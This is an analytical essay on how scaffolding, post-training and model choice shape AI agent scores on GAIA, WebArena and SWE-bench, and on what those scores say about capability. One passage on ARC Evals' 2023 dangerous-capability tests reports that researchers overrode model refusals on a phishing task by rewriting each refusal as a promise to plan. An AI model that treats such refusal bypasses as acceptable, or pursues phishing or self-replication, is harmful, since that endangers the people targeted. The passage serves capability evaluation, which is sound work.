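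Many benchmark papers report even less about the people they tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human baseline in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that read images as well as text, and only one stated a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests of AI models, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the model's. Neither of the 2023 papers fully meets this standard. Mialon and colleagues give the annotators' ages and degrees but not how many took part, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the students.

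### Which gaps survive

GAIA's 77-point gap is far too large for the selection of questions to explain. Even if every disagreement had been a human error, people would have scored 68.5%, 54 points above GPT-4's 14.6%. GPT-4 would probably not have done better on the discarded questions. But the gap compares a person using an ordinary computer with GPT-4 using the plugins of 2023, so it doesn't measure reasoning alone.

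The WebArena gap is also too large to be explained by the margin of error or by grading mistakes. At the low end of the margin of error, the students would still have scored about 72%, five times GPT-4's best score. Grading errors as large as those found in later audits could change GPT-4's score by a few points, but the gap is more than 60 points. How GPT-4 compared with the general public is less clear. People who had never used a code-sharing site would have done worse than the students, but they would have had to fail about six tasks in seven to do as badly as GPT-4.

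However, the 78% is a poor definition of "human level" for later agents, because it is the score of five students on their first try, at under two minutes a task.

SWE-bench had no defined human-level score. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues, almost certainly far fewer than a competent engineer would have, since most of the fixes were short. But the engineer might have resolved a third of the issues or most of them, depending on how often the hidden tests rejected a good fix.

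## Separating the model from its setup

The claim that the 2023 benchmarks understated GPT-4's ability can mean several things. One is that anyone using the public tools of 2023 could have got a higher score. Another is that a team could have got one by working on the scaffold for months, without changing the model. A third is that GPT-4 would have scored higher after further training on this kind of work, which would have changed its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

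The size of the elicitation gap depends on which of these changes count as a better setup. Experiments can only put a lower limit on the gap, because nobody knows the best possible scaffold.

Researchers can separate the model from its setup by changing either the model or the scaffold and keeping the other fixed.

### Simple agents built with public tools

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals tried to find out what an agent built with moderate effort could do in 2023. They combined three models with three scaffolds to make four agents. One used GPT-4 with only a shell and a way to record its reasoning. Another could also use a text-based browser and hand subtasks to fresh copies of GPT-4. The other two had the same extra features but ran on a pre-release version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent tried each of the 12 tasks once.

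| Task | Agents that completed it (of 4) | Agents that partly completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a filesystem | 4 | 0 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 | 0 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 | 0 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 | 2 |
| Set up the language model GPT-J on a rented server | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the seven other tasks | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. The agents often had a sensible plan and carried out many of its steps, but they could not get past obstacles. Asked to count the dogs in a picture, one agent decided to train its own image-recognition model and made up a dataset for it. In the phishing task, the GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as its target. Asked to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash, the Claude agent guessed where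 the scaffold was and ran a command that would have shut the scaffold down if it had been running on that machine.

When a model refused a task, people rewrote the refusal as a promise to make a plan and let the model continue. This happened ten times in the phishing run. The low scores therefore reflect the agents' ability rather than their willingness to do the tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues say that their results do not put an upper limit on what the models could do, since better scaffolds, custom tools or further training could produce stronger agents from the same models. But they thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not train the models further could build an agent able to earn money and copy itself to new machines.

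An independent programmer soon repeated nine of the tasks with a similar GPT-4 agent that could also control an ordinary Chrome browser. This agent completed all four tasks that any of the original agents had completed. It also created a Bitcoin wallet and partly succeeded at counting the dogs, but did not match the earlier partial success with GPT-J. The programmer spent two or three hours improving the prompt while working through the tasks, so the agent was partly tuned to them. Even so, the result suggests that a little extra work could improve GPT-4's performance somewhat, though not enough for it to complete most of the tasks.

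The evidence from the other benchmarks is mixed. AutoGPT, the best-known public agent of 2023, hardly improved GPT-4's score on GAIA. On SWE-bench Lite, giving GPT-4 Turbo a plain shell and one worked example roughly quadrupled its one-pass score, and a competent programmer could have built that setup in 2023.

### GPT-4 with months of scaffold work

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite varied with the scaffold, from 2.7% with the one-pass setup using BM25 retrieval to 28.3% with a system called CodeR. It argued that anyone assessing a model's risks should allow for scaffolds that outside developers might build later.

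*CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes five agents, all the same model with different prompts and commands. A "manager" reads the issue and chooses a plan. In the standard plan, a "reproducer" writes a script that triggers the bug, and a "fault localizer" looks for the code responsible. An "editor" then changes the code, and a "verifier" runs the script and the project's existing tests. For simple issues, the manager can choose a shorter plan. People wrote the plans in advance, and the software enforces the order of the steps, so the model does not have to keep track of it.

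The fault localizer partly relies on a method that is older than language models. It records which code runs during each test and gives each piece of code a suspicion score, such as

*f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

where *f* is the number of failing tests that run the code, *p* is the number of passing tests that run it, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. Suppose that the reproducer's script is the only failing test. Code that only the script runs scores 1, while code that three passing tests also run scores 1/√4, or 0.5. CodeR combines this score with a BM25 score for how well the file matches the issue. On 104 issues, the combination ranked a correct function first about 16% of the time, compared with 12% for BM25 alone and 7% for the tests alone.

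CodeR resolved 85 of the 300 issues. CodeR, SWE-agent and the one-pass run all used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the whole gain can be expressed as successive ratios between one model's scores.

| GPT-4 Turbo with | Issues resolved (of 300) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, BM25 files | 8 | – |
| Plain shell | 22 | × 2.75 |
| Plain shell and a worked example | 33 | × 1.50 |
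| SWE-agent | 54 | × 1.64 |
| CodeR | 85 | × 1.57 |

The ratios multiply to 10.6. On a multiplicative scale, more than a third of this gain came from letting the model use a shell at all. The order changes when the gain is counted in issues, since the shell added 14 and CodeR added 31 to SWE-agent's total.

The tenfold figure compares an agent with a model that could not act. Among the setups in which GPT-4 Turbo worked as an agent, the best score was just under four times the worst. The tenfold figure is also a ratio of successes, which were very rare at the start. CodeR removed 77 of the 292 failures, about a quarter.

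### Could something else explain the gain?

A change of model is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, because all the runs used the same dated version. However, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replaced the weights behind a model's name without notice. The GPT-4 of early 2023 was also a different model from the one in these runs, with a much smaller context window, and nobody has shown that it could have scored 28% with CodeR.

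Grading changed the totals only slightly. Chen and colleagues also graded the patches on their own test machines, where CodeR's total was 82 instead of 85 and SWE-agent's was 50 instead of 54. *UTBoost* (2025) added stricter tests to catch wrong patches that had passed, which lowered CodeR's total to 80 issues (26.67%), still ten times the one-pass total.

It is harder to rule out that the developers fitted CodeR to the benchmark. They report no separate development set, and they chose the balance between the two suspicion scores by trying different values on ten issues. This setting probably mattered little, since nearly every value gave the same result. They may have gained more from designing the whole system around this type of task. CodeR could also look up the most similar past issue and its fix, information the model lacked in the one-pass setup.

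CodeR submitted one patch per issue, so its score is not the best of several attempts, although the developers restarted a run when the software crashed. CodeR cost an average of $3.09 per issue, slightly more than SWE-agent's $2.51, with a limit of $8.

OpenAI compared the highest and lowest GPT-4 entries on a public leaderboard, and the top entry on any leaderboard is probably somewhat lucky. However, six runs of SWE-agent differed by only 1.4 percentage points, so this kind of luck could explain a point or two of CodeR's ten-point lead over SWE-agent, but not all of it.

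The choice of benchmark matters more. With GPT-4 Turbo, better scaffolds nearly tripled the score on WebArena and raised the score on GAIA's private test set almost fivefold. Scores rose by the largest factor on SWE-bench because its initial one-pass setup was the most restrictive.

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure which parts of CodeR helped, using 50 randomly chosen issues. The full system resolved 11 of them. It resolved seven without the fault localizer, and five without the separate agents and fixed plans. The sample is too small to rank the parts, but the results fit the view that how the work was organized mattered as well as the tools.

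### What further training added

Unlike a scaffold, post-training changes the model's weights. Developers usually do it after the model has learned from its main body of text, to teach it to follow instructions and use tools, among other things. METR (2024) tested agents built on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mix of fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

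METR itself then tried to improve the agents by adjusting the prompts, providing better tools and using extra computation on each task, with a second model trained to judge the agent's output. Together, these changes had a smaller effect than OpenAI's post-training. This is consistent with the large gains on SWE-bench, because METR started with working agents and so had already made the change that helped most there.

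The 26 points cannot simply be added to the 2023 benchmark scores, because the public versions of GPT-4 had already been through some post-training and METR describes its results as preliminary.

Kinniment and colleagues saw a similar effect. The agent with the released GPT-4 appears to have completed four of the 12 tasks, while the agent with the pre-release version completed only one. The researchers suggest that the training between the two versions may have helped, even though OpenAI intended it to make the model more helpful and less harmful, not to improve it at these tasks. But the pre-release agent was also limited to a much shorter prompt, about 6,000 words, so it had less room to keep track of what it had done.

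Outside developers generally could not train GPT-4 in 2023, so they could not have shown what further training might have achieved.

### Converting gains into training compute

A ten-point gain may be huge on one benchmark and trivial on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares different kinds of improvement by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement.

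Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores *p*, and an improvement such as a new tool raises its score to *p*\*. If a model without the improvement would need training computation *C*′ to reach *p*\*, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

A value of 5 means the improvement helped as much as five times the training would have. Most of the improvements studied scored above 5, and some scored above 20. The improvements included tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data. When an improvement required further training, that training was usually less than 1% of the original amount.

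"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" used results from other papers rather than new experiments. It looked for cases in which a smaller model with an improvement added after training beat a larger model without it. For example, GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The paper estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train, so LATS helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation on each problem, because it explored up to eight levels of possible solutions, with five candidates at each level and two calls to the model for every candidate.

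When no such pair of models was available, they sometimes assumed that each multiplication of training compute adds the same number of points. If *r* times as much compute adds *d* points and the improvement adds *g*, then

compute-equivalent gain = *r*^(*g*/*d*)

On trivia questions that require several facts, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points and LATS added 39 points to the score of a simpler agent. The formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it depends on only two data points.

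The formula can fail badly, as it does on SWE-bench Lite. In the one-pass setup, GPT-3.5 resolved one issue and GPT-4 Turbo resolved eight. If GPT-4 Turbo also took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, then a tenfold increase added seven resolved issues. CodeR added 77, so its compute-equivalent gain would be 10^(77/7), or a hundred billion. The number is so large mostly because a larger model helps little when it cannot open files or run code.

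Davidson and colleagues warn against comparing an agent with a model that has no tools. They say that comparing two agents would be better, although little data for that existed in 2023. They also note that researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their methods do best, which would make the estimates too high. Their work is good evidence that cheap improvements can matter a lot, but it does not give a usable figure for the agent benchmarks.

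### Different models in the same setup

The one-pass test compares models with the setup held fixed. On the full SWE-bench, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of issues and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released eight months later, resolved 3.79%. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude 2 resolved 9 of 300 issues and Claude 3 Opus resolved 13. Using a better model helped much less than giving GPT-4 Turbo a shell had.

However, the effect of a model depends on the setup in which it is tested.

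| Model | One pass, full benchmark | SWE-agent, full benchmark | One pass, Lite | SWE-agent, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% | 2.67% | 18.00% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% | 4.33% | 11.67% |

Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo in one pass but lower with the SWE-agent scaffold. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 9.5 and Claude 3 Opus's by 2.8. GPT-4 Turbo may have gained more because it often wrote malformed patches, a problem that SWE-agent removed, and because SWE-agent's developers had tuned the scaffold for that model. The share of a score attributable to the model therefore depends on the scaffold used for the comparison.

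Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On a live-website version of Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published research, a specialized scaffold beat the general one in nine of 12. The general scaffold was usually cheaper.

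They also used a language model to search the records of three benchmarks for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. About 40% of failed runs contained at least one. The agents might have failed those runs anyway, but the obstacles show that weak setups persisted after 2023.

### The shell-only leaderboard

The most useful comparison for SWE-bench uses mini swe agent, the small program that gives a model a shell and nothing else. According to SWE-bench's news page, it reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. Vals AI has since run it with many more models. These are some of the scores on its leaderboard as of September 2026:

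| Model | Score with the shell-only agent |
|---|---|
| Command A | 7.8% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

With the same scaffold, the highest score is more than 12 times the lowest, a slightly larger ratio than GPT-4 Turbo's between its best and worst scaffolds. The ratio between failure rates is far larger, as Command A failed on 92% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 3%.

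The results seem repeatable. In early 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported scores from the SWE-bench team's leaderboard of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Vals AI got 76.4% and 75.0% for the same two models.

The setup still varies somewhat. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the program may not be comparable. Version 1 reads commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling. Models also use very different numbers of tokens with the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 1.09 million per task and Command A about 81,000, so part of Claude Opus 5's advantage may come from being able to work for longer.

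When the scaffold is fixed, anything the model has learned to do without help is also credited to the model. In 2024, developers wrote plans, worked examples and special commands to guide GPT-4 Turbo. Later models could learn during training to plan, use a shell and check their own work. Some had probably also seen the benchmark's solutions, so the leaderboard overstates how much their general ability improved.

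The choice between well-made scaffolds seems to matter less for recent models. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.5 in two commercial coding agents, and it scored 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory, compared with 82.6% with the plain shell. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 88.6% with the shell. These differences are small as ratios, partly because the scores are near the maximum, but GPT-5.5 still failed over a third more tasks in Codex than with the shell. The commercial agents were cheaper, with Codex costing about half as much per task as the shell-only agent.

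A poor setup can still hide a model's ability. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and it says scores improved significantly when it retested the models. Because it changed all three together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

### How long a task could GPT-4 handle?

METR compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR first measures how long skilled people take on each task and runs each model about eight times on it. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of length *t*:

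P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* × log *t*)))

The constants *a* and *b* describe the model. The chance of success is 50% when log *t* = *a*/*b*, and METR calls this value of *t* the model's time horizon. Most of the models used the same scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1, so differences in time horizon mainly reflect differences between models.

METR originally estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 14.5 hours, more than a hundred times as long. At an 80% chance of success, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was only about an hour, so the 14.5-hour estimate does not mean it could reliably do a day's work.

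By 2026, METR had also changed its software and added more tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates were generally within the old margins of error. This is some evidence that the long-term trend does not depend on one test setup, although METR left out 19 other models, some because they were no longer available or would have needed large changes to the scaffold.

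A five-minute horizon fits GPT-4's difficulties with SWE-bench, where most fixes would take an engineer longer. It fits WebArena less well. Students averaged 110 seconds per task there, so a simple reading of the horizon would predict a score above 50%, but GPT-4 scored 14%. GPT-4 may have been worse at using websites than at software work, which makes up most of METR's tasks. But GPT-4 Turbo reached almost 46% with a better web scaffold, which suggests that the original setup also lowered GPT-4's score.

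### What needed better models

Two of the three benchmarks are now close to their maximum scores, but the systems at the top use much newer models.

| Benchmark | Score in the original or simplest setup | Best GPT-4 Turbo score with a better scaffold | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2.67% (Lite, one pass) | 28.33% (Lite) | 97.0% (Verified, September 2026) |
| WebArena | 14.41% | 45.7% (some graders repaired) | 69.6% (some answers corrected, 2025) |
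| GAIA | 14.6% | 32.3% (test set) | 93.4% (test set, June 2026) |

The columns are not exactly comparable. SWE-bench Verified leaves out many faulty tasks that may have held back the scores on Lite, and the first scores for WebArena and GAIA came from older versions of GPT-4. The WebArena figure is older than the others and may no longer be the best. Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores are so high. OpenAI stopped reporting its own results in February 2026, when it concluded that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test.

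On GAIA, the score rose by about 79 percentage points between 2023 and June 2026. GPT-4 Turbo with a team of agents accounts for about 18 of those points, less than a quarter. The rest came after developers moved to newer models, though they also kept improving their scaffolds. On WebArena, better scaffolds for GPT-4 Turbo account for more than half of the rise to 69.6%, so the first WebArena score seems to have understated what existing models could do more than the first GAIA score did.

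The clearest evidence from SWE-bench is that GPT-4o, which is roughly in the same class as GPT-4 Turbo, failed on 61% of the Verified tasks even with Agentless, a procedure designed for such issues. Claude Opus 5 failed on 3% with only a shell. No scaffold has brought a GPT-4-class model close to that result, while the newest models need very little scaffolding to reach it. They still need some way to act, which GPT-5-nano lacked in the one-pass test, where it resolved nothing.
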